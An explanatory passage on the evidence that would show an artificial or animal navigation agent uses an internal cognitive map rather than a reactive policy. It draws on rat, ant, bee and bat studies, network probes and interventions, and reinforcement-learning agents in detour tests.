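# Cognitive maps in artificial navigation agents: what would show an internal map rather than a reactive policy

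## What a cognitive map is and how it differs from simpler ways of navigating

A cognitive map is an internal representation of the layout of an environment that can guide an animal or program along routes it has not taken before. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1940s to explain how rats find food in mazes, and biologists have argued ever since over whether rats, bees, bats, chimpanzees or people have such maps. The same question now applies to artificial navigation agents, which are computer programs, some of them controlling robots, that learn to find their way to a goal. Such an agent may hold a map of its surroundings, or it may have learned only which move to make in response to what it senses.

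An agent, living or artificial, that walks straight to a goal along an apparently new path may be using a map, but simpler explanations would produce the same path. The agent might have seen the goal, or a tree beside it, and headed for that. It might have kept a running total of its own movements, which gives the direct way back to the starting point without any record of what lies between. Or it might have walked the path before, unobserved. Most disputes about cognitive maps are about whether an experimenter has ruled out these alternatives.

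### From rats in mazes to a definition

The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948. He was arguing against colleagues who held that a rat in a maze merely responds to one stimulus after another, and that training strengthens some connections between a sight or smell and a movement and weakens others, as in a telephone exchange. Tolman thought the rat's brain worked more like a map room, combining incoming signals into a "tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment" that determines what the rat does next. He distinguished narrow strip maps, which link the rat's present position to the goal by a single path, from comprehensive maps, which cover a wider area. Both produce the same behaviour until something changes, so an experimenter has to move the start or block the route to tell them apart.

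Tolman had several kinds of evidence for cognitive maps, including latent learning, in which rats learn the layout of a maze without reward. The best known was a 1946 shortcut experiment, in which Tolman and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered 18 straight paths fanning out from a central table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) ran to the end of the path that led almost exactly to the old food site, twice as many as chose any other path. The result is weaker than its fame suggests. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collected the 13 published studies that used this design and found shortcut choices above chance in only 17% of their 47 experiments. The original maze also had a lamp beside the food, so the rats could have run towards the light, although in later versions only human participants did so more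 often than chance.

Tolman left the contents of the map vague. The neuroscientists O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarising their 1978 book, tried to specify them and tied the map to the hippocampus, a brain structure in which some of a rat's neurons fire only at particular places. They contrasted the map with route strategies, in which an animal either approaches an object, such as a light, or makes a set movement at a cue, such as a right turn at the corner. A map consists of places joined by the distances and directions between them. An animal with a map can recognise a place from any few of the things it perceives there, so losing one landmark does little harm, whereas a route fails when a landmark disappears or the steps come in the wrong order. The animal can also use the map to head for somewhere out of sight by any open path.

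A map needs to describe where things are in a frame fixed to the environment (an allocentric description) rather than relative to the observer's body (an egocentric one). For example, if the red ball on a billiard table is to the left of the blue one when seen from one end, it is to the right when seen from the other, though neither ball has moved. "To the left" is therefore an egocentric description, while the ball's position on the table is an allocentric one.

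Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, draws from the 1978 book three properties that most researchers now accept as defining a cognitive map. It is metric, meaning that it represents distances and directions in the space itself, independently of the objects there. It is unitary, meaning that it combines different kinds of spatial information in one connected representation. And it is allocentric, meaning that it stays the same wherever on the map the animal is. An animal with such a map could work out a path from any point on it to any other, which is why taking a new shortcut became the standard test.

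### A wider definition, and maps that are only graphs

The psychologist Charles Gallistel used the term "cognitive map" more broadly, for any record in the nervous system of the geometry of the surroundings that an animal uses to plan its movements. By this definition, every animal that represents space at all has a cognitive map, including one that follows a remembered chain of landmarks. The remaining question is which geometry the record preserves, perhaps true distances and angles, or only which places connect. This question has led to some precise experiments. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals*, for example, describes vervet monkeys that look at least three destinations ahead when they choose a foraging route. But the broad definition does little to distinguish a map from a set of learned responses, because almost anything that reaches its goal would qualify.

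The narrow definition also has a difficulty, because an agent can be very flexible without a metric map. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, give the example of a visitor who has wandered round a city centre and wants to return to a coffee shop. The visitor may not know its direction or distance, but if they have learned how the streets connect, they can combine pieces walked on different occasions into a route shorter than their original one. This knowledge forms a graph, a network of places (nodes) joined by passable paths (edges). It allows detours and new combinations of paths, but it gives no direction for cutting across ground where no known path runs. Chrastil and Warren also describe a labelled graph, which adds rough local distances and angles without requiring them all to fit one coordinate system.

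In a test of this, 32 people walked freely for ten minutes through a virtual hedge maze containing eight objects. They then had to take the shortest route from one object to another, and on 40% of trials a barrier closed one of the shortest paths. They reached the target on 53.3% of unobstructed trials and 59.8% of detours, where guessing would give 12.5%. Among the successful trials, 62.6% of the unobstructed routes and 90.1% of the detours were new to the walker. In an earlier experiment in the same maze, participants had to walk to the target in a straight line. Their average error was around 70 degrees, and half of them were near the 90 degrees that guessing gives. So people who know well how places connect may have almost no usable sense of the direction between them. On failed unobstructed trials, 73.0% of the routes were also new, so a new route is weak evidence of spatial knowledge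 unless the walker also reaches the target.

The line between a labelled graph and a metric map is probably not very sharp. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* points out that the graph's labels could become so accurate with experience that no pointing task would separate the two. *Metric information in cognitive maps* counts both as maps because both let an animal infer new routes from pieces of old ones. That definition is sensible if the aim is to separate maps from learned responses, but it then matters to say which kind of map an agent has.

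The table below lists the main possibilities. It largely follows the scheme for animals and robots in *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience* (Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues, 2023), but adds the labelled graph.

| Way of navigating | What the agent holds | What this allows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming | The sight or sound of something at the goal | A straight path from anywhere within range | The goal is out of range |
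| Guidance | How the landmarks lie around the goal | Reaching a hidden goal from a new side | The landmarks are out of view |
| Vector movement | A distance and direction, usually from adding up past movements | A straight path over unfamiliar ground | Errors build up with distance |
| Route | A fixed sequence of subgoals | Fast travel on a familiar path | A missed cue or a blocked step |
| Graph | Places and the paths between them | Detours and new combinations of known paths | Ground with no known path |
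| Labelled graph | The same, with rough local distances and angles | Short detours and approximate shortcuts | Precise directions over long distances |
| Metric map | Positions in one coordinate frame | Any start to any goal, shortcuts included | Heavy demands on memory and computation |

### Bennett's objection

In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett reviewed claims of cognitive maps in insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans, and concluded that nobody had shown any animal to have one in the sense of Tolman and of O'Keefe and Nadel. His argument concerns whether a shortcut is evidence of a map. Suppose a hive stands at the foot of a V, and its bees feed on some trips at site A, at the top of one arm, and on others at site B, at the top of the other. One day a bee flies directly from A to B. The biologist James Gould reported flights of this kind in 1986 and took them as evidence of a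 map. Bennett replied that such a flight proves nothing until the experimenter has ruled out three other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the animal had taken the route before. To rule this out in a wild animal, researchers would have to track it before the experiment, perhaps from birth, and few had done anything like that.

Another is path integration, in which the animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. If step i has length dᵢ and direction θᵢ, the position relative to the start is the sum of the vectors dᵢ(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ), and the negative of that sum points straight home. This requires some sense of direction and of distance covered, but no landmarks. Bennett was thinking mainly of returns to a starting point, but desert ants have since shown that the same arithmetic can also link two places that are both away from home.

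Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, trained ants in Tunisia to run from the nest to two feeders along channels whose walls hid the landscape. Feeder A was 4.5 metres away, and feeder B was 5.7 metres away in a direction 45 degrees to one side. The experimenters then removed feeder A and let the ants into a new channel that ran through A's former position along the line to B. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the side towards B. Of 17 ants that had visited only A, 8 made their first U-turn on the left and 9 on the right. An ant that has stored the two trips as vectors **a** and **b** can get the shortcut by subtraction, **b** − **a**. The length of that vector is √(4.5² + 5.7² − 2 × 4.5 × 5.7 × cos 45°), or about 4.1 metres, the true distance between the feeders. Two positions in a single nest-centred frame already make a very small map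 in Gallistel's sense, but the ants needed no record of landmarks or of the ground between the feeders, which was Bennett's point.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the bee recognises a familiar landmark from a new angle. A bee at A may be able to see the trees near B, fly towards them, and then find the food as it normally does. This is a route strategy, which a map was supposed to go beyond. Later attempts to repeat Gould's experiment are consistent with this explanation, since other groups either failed to get the same result or got it only when prominent landmarks were visible across the gap. Computer models also supported an explanation without a map. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) describes an artificial network for insect navigation built from separate vector and landmark memories.

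Bennett applied the same reasoning to a much-admired experiment on chimpanzees. In 1973 the psychologist Emil Menzel had chimpanzees carried around a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food in it. When released later, they remembered the hiding places and took shortcuts between them instead of retracing the experimenter's path. Bennett considered this an impressive feat of memory but not proof of a map, because a chimpanzee could have walked towards a landmark it recognised and, once there, recognised others beside the food. This explains each leg of the journey well, but it less directly explains why the chimpanzees visited the hiding places in an order that kept the total distance short. Even so, an animal that always went to the nearest spot it recognised would often take a short route too.

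Bennett found no study that had ruled out all three simpler explanations. Even if the routes were new, as the researchers claimed, no study had ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks. None of the studies of people that Bennett found had even tried. Bennett recommended that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map", because experimenters had spent at least 15 years failing to exclude these explanations and because the definitions in use contradicted one another.

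### What the bats add

That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it, because failing to rule out simpler explanations does not show that animals lack maps. Still, defenders of the idea have had to look for data that rule those explanations out. They have come closest with wild bats, using tracking equipment that did not exist in 1996.

The hardest thing to show was that a route was new to the animal. Harten, Katz and colleagues, in *The ontogeny of a mammalian cognitive map in the real world*, did this by fitting 22 young Egyptian fruit bats with satellite positioning devices and recording every foraging flight for months, starting with their first flight outdoors. They found many straight flights between familiar places along lines that the bat had never flown. Many of these neither began nor ended at the roost, which Miller takes as a sign that path integration was probably not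 responsible. That inference looks shaky after the ant experiment, because an animal with two stored vectors can travel between two feeding places without going home. Better evidence comes from bats that the researchers caught and released in unfamiliar places. These bats had made no outward journey of their own to add up, yet many flew home in a straight line.

Landmarks are harder to rule out. Harten's team used a drone to film what the bats could have seen from various points on their routes. Miller finds the results compelling but still thinks the bats may sometimes have steered by beacons visible from far away. In *Cognitive map-based navigation in wild bats*, Toledo, Shohami and colleagues tracked 172 fruit bats and moved some of them to other release sites. They used simulations and analyses of the flight tracks to argue that strategies without a map could not have produced the bats'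 frequent shortcuts. According to TheScienceBreaker's *How does the bat find the tree with a cognitive map*, the new shortcuts were as straight as flights along familiar lines, and one bat made such a shortcut more than five months after tracking began. Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues perhaps address the beacon problem most directly. In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, they found that displaced pipistrelles could work out where they were and travel several kilometres using echolocation alone. Echoes return only from nearby objects, so a landmark at home cannot have guided such a bat from the start.

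Together, the bat studies make Bennett's sweeping conclusion hard to maintain, although no single flight is conclusive. They do not strengthen the laboratory evidence. *Navigation outside of the box*, which is sympathetic to the idea of cognitive maps, acknowledges that purely behavioural demonstrations in laboratory rats and in humans are still controversial. Duvelle and Grieves criticise the sunburst maze evidence but hold that the wider theory survives because several other lines of evidence support it, including brain recordings. Mackintosh (2002), in *Do not ask whether they have a cognitive map*, urged colleagues to ask how animals find their way about instead. Miller agrees, arguing that a shortcut sets only a lower limit on how complex the animal's representation must be and reveals little about the mechanism.

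### Looking inside an artificial agent

Researchers can directly study the mechanism an artificial agent uses to navigate, because they can inspect and change every number inside it.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, and in a trained agent it is usually a neural network. The simplest kind, a reactive policy, chooses each action from the current input alone, with no memory and no internal model of the layout. If two corridor junctions look exactly alike, a reactive policy has to treat them alike, even when the goal is to the left of one and to the right of the other. A recurrent network can respond differently at each junction because it has a memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step it combines the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ with the new input xₜ to produce an updated state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and bases its action on the result. This memory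 is not necessarily a map, since the hidden state might hold only a count of the turns so far or a path-integration vector.

Where an agent could store a map depends on its training. If it trains in one unchanging maze, information about the layout can build up in the network's weights, the connection strengths that training sets. If the agent is then put in a house it didn't train in, and its weights no longer change, any map of that house has to form in the hidden state during the visit.

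A probe is a small model trained to predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. Researchers use one to find out what the hidden state contains. They let the agent walk around, record its hidden state h and true position at each step, and fit a simple formula such as position ≈ Wh + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a constant. If the formula accurately predicts position on walks not used in the fitting, the hidden state carries information about position.

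A probe that recovers an agent's position is easy to overinterpret, so it needs controls. The most important is an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Such a recurrent network still mixes its recent inputs into its hidden state, and if those inputs include the agent's movements or distinctive views, a probe can often recover position from the mixture. If the probe explains 90% of the variation in position for the trained agent and 85% for the untrained one, training has added little, and reporting only the 90% would be misleading. Another control is to fit a probe to the raw input, because the agent's current view may be enough to identify its position. Elapsed time can also be enough. If every walk starts at the same door and follows a similar route, the number of steps taken predicts position quite well. The probe must also be simple, since a large one might compute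 position from traces of past movements in the hidden state.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it. For example, in a sunburst maze study that Duvelle and Grieves discuss, experimenters recorded head-direction cells, neurons that fire when a rat faces a particular way, in four rats over 16 test sessions. The cells kept their preferred directions to within one degree on average between training and test, so their activity showed which way the rat was facing. Yet the rats took the shortcut only once in the 16 sessions and made 5.5 errors on average. Parra-Barrero and colleagues make the general point that finding a spatial representation in the brain hints at how an animal is navigating but does not settle the question.

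An intervention goes further by deliberately changing a network's internal activity to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose a probe has found the pattern in the hidden state that represents position, and a researcher changes that pattern to represent the hall while the agent is in the kitchen. If the agent uses the pattern to navigate, its next moves should be the right ones for reaching the goal from the hall. If its behaviour does not change, it was probably not using the pattern. This test also needs a control, because any large disturbance may cause the agent to make mistakes. A random change of the same size should not have the same effect.

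Brain damage alone is weak evidence because the prediction has to be specific. In another of the sunburst studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged before training spread their choices evenly over the paths, while rats damaged after training still took the shortcut more often than chance. This may be because the hippocampus builds the map and other regions then use it, but the rats may also have only been picking whichever path was closest to the old route. The shortcut lay right beside the path they had learned, and most rats in a second group chose the path on the other side of the learned one.

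The desert ant experiment comes closer to a proper intervention. An ant inside a channel sees only a strip of sky, which distorts its compass by an amount that researchers can calculate from the time of day. Voegeli and colleagues could therefore work out where each ant should mistakenly place feeder B. The searches peaked closer to these mistaken positions than to the true one, whether the error made the distance too short or too long. This is much better evidence than the count of first U-turns that the ants steered by a stored vector, because they went wrong in the way that explanation predicts.

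### Five criteria

We can then use five criteria to judge whether an artificial agent has an internal map. An agent may meet only some of them.

1. The agent encodes its position, its heading and the goal. A probe can test this, provided that an untrained network and the raw input do clearly worse.

2. It encodes the layout in a common frame. The agent's own position is not enough, since path integration supplies that without any layout. The encoding has to cover other places too, such as where the walls are or which rooms connect, and it should not change merely because the agent has turned round.

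3. This encoding supports new starts, new goals, detours and shortcuts. These are separate tests. An agent with a graph can manage a detour and still have no means of cutting straight across unexplored ground, and an agent that copes with a new start may fail when the goal moves.

4. Changing the encoding changes the route accordingly. The new route should be the one that suits the altered map, and a random change of equal size should not produce it.

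5. Simpler explanations are excluded. Bennett's three rivals all apply to artificial agents, and some are easier to deal with there: a computer can log every step the agent has ever taken, and an experimenter can switch off its vision or its sense of movement. Novelty takes some care even so, because a path that is new within one test may have come up thousands of times in training.

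## A network with no memory that finds a hidden goal

To rule out simpler explanations for an agent's behaviour, an experimenter has to know how much a simple agent can do. Govoni and Romanczuk (2025), in *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, tested this for a reactive policy by training tiny networks to reach an unmarked patch in an open square arena from random starting points. Researchers often assume that finding an unmarked goal requires a cognitive map. The networks had no memory and received no information about their own movements or, in the basic version, about distance. They still learned to reach the patch from all over the arena.

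### The agent and its training

The arena is 1,000 units on each side and the patch has a radius of 50 units. The agent's only input comes from eight rays that fan out over a 144-degree field of view. For each ray, the network receives a code that identifies the wall it hits as north, south, east or west, so the whole view is 32 zeros and ones. A wall 10 units away produces the same code as one 900 units away. The only useful information is therefore where one wall meets the next in the field of view, which gives the agent the rough directions of the corners relative to its heading.

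The network has fewer than 300 adjustable numbers. A small convolutional network processes the view, applying the same few weights at every position. The result passes through one layer of artificial neurons to a single output. Information flows only forwards, and nothing carries over to the next step.

That single output, a number *a* between −1 and 1, sets both the turn and the speed. The agent turns by 90*a* degrees. Sharper turns slow it down, with its speed falling steadily from 2 units per step when *a* is 0 to zero when *a* is −1 or 1. At *a* = 0.5, for instance, it turns 45 degrees and moves one unit.

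Govoni and Romanczuk trained the networks with an evolutionary algorithm. In each of 1,000 generations, the algorithm tested 50 slightly different sets of weights, running each 20 times, and then shifted the weights towards the sets that performed better. The score was the time taken to reach the patch plus any distance still remaining, so lower was better. The distance term matters mostly at the beginning, when few networks reach the patch and time alone would not distinguish those that end near it from those that end far away.

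### How two corners fix a turn

Two quite different strategies evolved under these conditions. Govoni and Romanczuk call one "indirect sequential". The agent travels in a straight line, often not towards the patch, then makes one sharp turn and travels in another, repeating this until a line takes it to the patch.

The turning points lie on arcs across the arena, each joining two neighbouring corners. They form arcs because all the points from which two corners appear a given angle apart lie on an arc through both corners. If the angle is 90 degrees, for example, the arc is a half circle with the wall as its diameter, and it passes through the centre of the arena. When the moving agent reaches an arc at the right heading, two of its rays cross the two corners at the same moment, both wall codes change, and the output jumps from "straight on" to "turn".

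Govoni and Romanczuk searched numerically for the positions where two rays hit two corners at once and found the same arcs, which they describe as elliptical. The arcs shifted when they moved one corner of the arena or changed a trained agent's field of view or speed. The ideal arcs happen to pass through the patch with the standard field of view but miss it with a slightly narrower or wider one. Networks trained with those narrower or wider views turned faster on the approach, which moved the turning points back to a useful place.

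The other strategy, biased diffusive, looks much less orderly. The agent loops and spins while drifting towards the patch. At any one spot it faces many directions in turn, and its responses to those views add up to a slight push. The pushes, averaged over 64 headings at each location, converge near the patch. Govoni and Romanczuk compare these paths to those of sperm cells, which swim in helices towards an egg by sampling the concentration of a chemical as they go.

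To avoid classifying the strategies by appearance alone, Govoni and Romanczuk measured how long agents kept their initial heading. If φ(t) is the heading at time t, the average of cos(φ(t₀ + t) − φ(t₀)) over many runs is 1 while all the agents hold their course, and falls as they turn away. In clear cases, this average fell below one half within 90 steps for the biased diffusive agents and after 105 to 140 steps for the indirect sequential ones. Some agents were hybrids, which the researchers classified partly by eye, so the strategies are clusters on a continuum.

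Noise in the visual angles disrupted the indirect sequential agents, which depend on a few precise views, but the biased diffusive agents coped well because they sample many views. However, the biased diffusive agents performed best with 16 rays, while the indirect sequential agents needed only 8 to do about equally well.

A third strategy, direct pathing, appeared when each ray also carried the distance to the wall, on a logarithmic scale. These agents went almost straight to the patch from anywhere, and with the full distance signal their times approached the theoretical minimum. As Govoni and Romanczuk weakened the signal, direct paths became rarer and then disappeared. This is probably the most awkward result for anyone who relies on behaviour alone to detect a map, because a map is supposed to provide a straight path to a hidden goal from any starting point. However, the simulation gives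 the agent these distances directly, whereas an animal has to work them out from two eyes, its own motion or memory.

A probe would help little here. Because the walls are all different, it could probably decode a rough position from these networks' activity, but it could decode much the same from the 32 input numbers.

### Rats in the water maze

The closest animal experiment is the Morris water maze. A rat or mouse swims in a round pool, usually one to two metres across, until it finds a platform 10 to 15 centimetres wide just under the surface of cloudy water. With practice it learns to reach the platform from different sides, guided by things it can see in the room.

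Many rodents end up swimming straight to the platform, like the direct pathing agents. Others set off in a clearly wrong direction and then turn abruptly towards the platform, which researchers usually call "indirect search". Some head towards the platform but spin on the way, which some researchers have dismissed as nonsense movements. Govoni and Romanczuk suggest that these odd paths may be working strategies, similar to those their networks evolved, rather than failed attempts to swim straight.

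The network's paths resemble the rats' only in shape. A round pool has no corners, and at a rat's swimming speed the simulated arena would be 75 metres across, so rats can't be using exactly the same arcs. Govoni and Romanczuk think the brain has both a map system and a system of direct responses to what the animal perceives, and that researchers have neglected the responses. But reaching a hidden platform from varied starting points can no longer count on its own as evidence of a map.

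### A shortcut without a map

Insects have memory, and a little of it is enough to produce new shortcuts. Cruse and Wehner's network keeps a running total of the insect's movements since it left the nest, the current vector **c**. When the insect finds food at site A, it stores a copy of this total as **a**, and at site B it stores **b** in the same way. To revisit B, it steers along **b** − **c**, which shrinks to zero as it arrives. Motivation units select which stored vector is used, so the memory of B has no influence while the insect is heading for A.

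Suppose A is 3 metres north of the nest, and B is 4 metres east and 3 metres north of it. The insect walks to A and finds no food, so the unit for A switches off and the unit for B switches on. Its current vector is (0, 3) and its stored vector for B is (4, 3). The difference is (4, 0), so the insect walks 4 metres due east to B along a line it has never travelled. The walk to A has already put A's position into the running total, so the network doesn't need to subtract one stored vector from another, which it cannot do.

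Cruse and Wehner also proposed an experiment to distinguish their model from a map. An insect that reaches A on its own would take the same shortcut to B in either case, so the experimenter catches the insect as it leaves the nest and carries it to A. Its running total is still (0, 0), so an insect that works like the model will follow (4, 3) from A and end up 3 metres north of B. An insect that can combine its memories of A and B will recognise A and go due east.

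### The dispute over bees

Cruse and Wehner were responding to *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (Menzel, Greggers and colleagues, 2005), which used radar to record the complete flights of bees caught and released somewhere unexpected. Bees taken from a feeder first flew the course that would have led home from the feeder, then searched in widening loops. Most finally flew straight to the hive, but some went to the feeder first. Menzel's group concluded that the bees had found their position on a map. In Cruse and Wehner's simulation, a lost bee searches until it happens on a landmark that it has learned to associate with a compass direction for home. The bees that visited the feeder first are harder to explain this way, because Cruse and Wehner had to assume that the drives to go home and to forage were both active and alternated.

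According to *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023), the two camps largely agree on what a map would be. They disagree about whether an insect combines its memories into one representation that it consults before choosing where to go, or keeps them in separate processes whose outputs are combined only to produce the next movement. Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel trained under the same mentor and jointly argued against maps in bees in 1990, but Menzel later changed his mind. He accepts that the model reproduces the radar results, but he doesn't accept that it is the simpler explanation, because nobody knows how the insect brain does it.

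In 2014 Menzel and colleagues in New Zealand tested whether a sun compass could explain how bees find their way home. They anaesthetised bees for six hours, which delayed the internal clock that bees use to read direction from the sun. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Maps in Their Heads* (2014), the bees first flew the wrong way but then got home as quickly and accurately as untreated ones. The biologist Fred Dyer told Scientific American that this was good evidence against navigation by adding vectors tied to the sun, but not yet good evidence for a map.

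In a 2014 reply, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung, Collett, Dyer and ten colleagues offered another explanation. They reconstructed the skyline at the site at the coarse resolution of a bee's eye, and compared the view from the feeder towards the hive with the views from two release points. At both points, the best match lay near the direction of the hive. A bee could therefore find the direction home by turning until the scene looked most like one it remembered, without a compass or a record of the layout. The reconstruction shows that this information was available to the bees, but not that they used it. Menzel and his colleagues replied that the evidence for this kind of guidance came from walking insects.

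More recent work has narrowed the gap between the two positions. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, trained bumblebees with clipped wings to walk to a feeder in a featureless arena, with polarised light as their only compass. They then rotated the light by 90 degrees, and over repeated trips the bees learned the new direction home. When the researchers carried them to the feeder, so they had no outward walk from which to work out the way home, 13 bees mostly set off in the new direction but also searched, to a lesser degree, where the old one would have led. They seem to have kept two home vectors in long-term memory.

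Patel and colleagues suggest that bees could use a "vector map", attaching such vectors to familiar places and combining them. This would fix a weakness in the Cruse and Wehner model, in which a lost insect cannot correct its running total until it returns to the nest. Menzel's account has moved in a similar direction. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), he describes the bee's memory as a network of locations. According to *The internal maps of insects*, the remaining dispute is whether insects can use their geometric information flexibly, for instance to plan a route.

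### Adding up stored journeys

*Spatial inference without a cognitive map* (Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar mechanism, called higher-order path integration, for rats and pigeons. An animal stores the vector for each journey together with the places where the journey starts and ends. It can then join two stored vectors only if one ends where the other begins. For example, it can join A→B and B→C to get A→C.

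They apply this to a 2007 experiment by William Roberts and colleagues. The maze was a cross with a distinctive box at the end of each arm and walls that hid the room outside. Rats first learned their way between boxes A, B and D while the arm to C was shut. Some then travelled from B to C. For the test, the experimenters fed the rats in C, put them in D, closed all the old alleys and opened two new ones round the outside. Only the rats that had travelled from B to C reliably chose the alley to C, although no rat had ever gone from D to C. Habit does not explain the choice, because the trip from B to C had required a left turn and the test required a right turn.

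If the centre of the cross is at (0, 0) and each arm is 1 metre long, with D to the north, B to the south and C to the west, then the journey from D to B is (0, −2) and the journey from B to C is (−1, 1). Their sum, (−1, −1), is the straight line from D to C, which points south-west and is about 1.41 metres long.

Ordinary path integration could not have supplied this vector, because the rats had never made a continuous journey from D to C. Bouchekioua and colleagues also argue that a map made of place cells, the neurons that fire at particular places, could not have helped, since the rats had never been in the outer alleys. But this is a narrow idea of a map, and a map that records the distances and directions between places, as O'Keefe and Nadel proposed, would give the same vector as the sum above. A set of vectors anchored to recognisable places is also very close to a labelled graph,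 and Bouchekioua and colleagues accept that their model fits Gallistel's broad definition of a cognitive map. The rats' choice is therefore good evidence that they had combined separate memories, but it doesn't show that they had a metric map of the whole maze.

### One arena and one goal

The insect and rat models store a goal's position in memory, so they can handle a new goal after the animal has visited it. Govoni and Romanczuk's networks can't, because the patch does not appear in their input and training has to build its position into the weights over roughly a million practice runs. If an experimenter moved the patch, every view in the arena would stay the same, and the agent would keep going to the old place. A reactive policy could follow a moving goal only if its input contained information about the goal's location.

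Govoni and Romanczuk moved a corner of the arena to find out what controlled the turns, but they did not test whether the agents could cope with a different room or with inner walls. An inner wall would hide some corners and change the views that the turns depend on. Reactive rules can sometimes get round obstacles. The Bug algorithm in robotics, for example, follows the edge of whatever is in the way, but it must be given the direction of the goal.

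## Two tests taken from rat experiments: changed barriers and unrewarded learning

Govoni and Romanczuk's networks never had to use what they had learned for a new purpose. Two kinds of rat experiment require this. In a detour test, the experimenter blocks a familiar route and watches which way the animal goes instead. In a latent learning test, the animal explores a maze without reward, and the experimenter adds food only later. Psychologists since Tolman have often taken success in either test as evidence of an internal model of the maze. However, some agents pass one test and fail the other, depending on what they store.

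### The Tartarus Maze

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) built the Tartarus Maze to compare people, rats and programs on the same problem. The maze, described in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, is a square floor of 100 removable tiles. The goal is one tile that looks like all the others and never moves. Removing tiles leaves gaps that force a detour, and putting them back opens shortcuts.

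Nine rats ran on a tiled floor two metres across for a reward of chocolate milk. Eighteen people explored a virtual copy through a headset and earned money for reaching the goal. The only landmark was a black curtain along one side. The experimenters rubbed milk into the other tiles so that the rats could not find the goal by smell. In the virtual version, fog hid everything except the curtain and the neighbouring tiles.

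The rats and people first learned to find the goal on the complete floor. They then faced 25 layouts with gaps, with ten 45-second trials on each. Every trial on a layout began from a different place, and the shortest route became more winding from one trial to the next. Because only the gaps change, the Tartarus Maze avoids a weakness of the sunburst maze, where rats trained in one maze and were tested in another. Duvelle and Grieves concluded that such a switch cannot give robust evidence of map-based shortcuts.

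Simulated agents navigated the same layouts on a 10 by 10 grid. Their task was easier in one respect, because the program gave them their exact tile, while the rats and people had to work out their position from the curtain and their own movements.

### Three kinds of agent

The agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions maximise value, the total reward it can expect in future. Later rewards count for less, at a rate set by the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter.

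De Cothi's team compared three types of agent, which differ in what they store. Suppose a maze has five rooms. Room A, the start, has one door to room E and another to room B, which leads to C and then to D. The agent can go through each door in only one direction. Room D holds 10 units of food, room E holds 1 unit, and a run ends when the agent reaches either room.

A model-free agent learns the value of each action directly. A common method, Q-learning, stores a number Q(s, a) for taking door a out of room s. Each time the agent goes through a door into a new room s′, it updates the number:

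Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R(s′) is the food in the new room, the "max" term is the value of the best door out of that room, and the learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the old value. With γ at 0.5, the door from C to D has a value of 10 after learning, the door from B to C has 5, and the door from A to B has 2.5. The door from A to E has a value of 1, so the agent in room A goes to B. The agent has no record that D lies beyond B, and it behaves like a reactive policy whose input is its current location.

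In this maze, a model-based agent stores which door leads where and which rooms hold food. Before moving, it searches through the possible routes, adds up the discounted rewards on each and takes the best. In the Tartarus simulations, this agent had a grid of ones and zeros that recorded which tiles were present. It corrected the grid whenever it was next to a changed tile, and planned a route from there to the goal using A-star, a standard shortest-path search.

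The remaining agent uses a successor representation, a table M of how often it can expect to visit each place in future from each other place. Like rewards, later visits count for less. If T is a table of the probabilities of moving from one room to another in a single step, then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I, the identity matrix, counts the room the agent is in now. The agent separately stores a list R of the reward in each room. Multiplying the two gives the value of every room, V = MR, without any search. If the agent has explored the five rooms by choosing at random between the two doors in A, its table is as follows.

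| Starting from | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Room B is therefore worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and room E is worth 1. The agent can build this table without knowing T. After each step from s to s′, it shifts the row for s towards one visit to s plus γ times the row for s′.

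### Moving the food and closing a door

All three agents go from A to B at first. In one test, the experimenter swaps the food, so that D holds 1 unit and E holds 10, and carries the agent to both rooms to see the change. In a separate test, the experimenter leaves the food where it was but shuts the door from C to D, then carries the agent to C, where it finds the door shut. In each test the agent then starts again from A, and it values the two rooms it can enter as follows.

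| Agent | After the food moves | After the door closes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | B 2.5, E 1: wrongly goes to B | B 2.5, E 1: wrongly goes to B |
| Successor representation | B 0.25, E 10: goes to E | B 2.5, E 1: wrongly goes to B |
| Model-based | B 0.25, E 10: goes to E | B 0, E 1: goes to E |

Seeing the food in a new place does not change the model-free agent's stored values for the doors in A. Updates carry the change back only one door at a time. Even if each update completely replaced the old value, the agent would make three wasted runs through B before it switched to E.

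The successor agent adapts to the new food immediately because it stores reward separately from the table of expected visits. It adapts more slowly to the closed door. When it finds the door shut, it corrects the row for C, but the row for B still predicts visits to D and won't change until the agent walks from B to C again. The model-based agent only has to delete one connection, and its next search takes the deletion into account.

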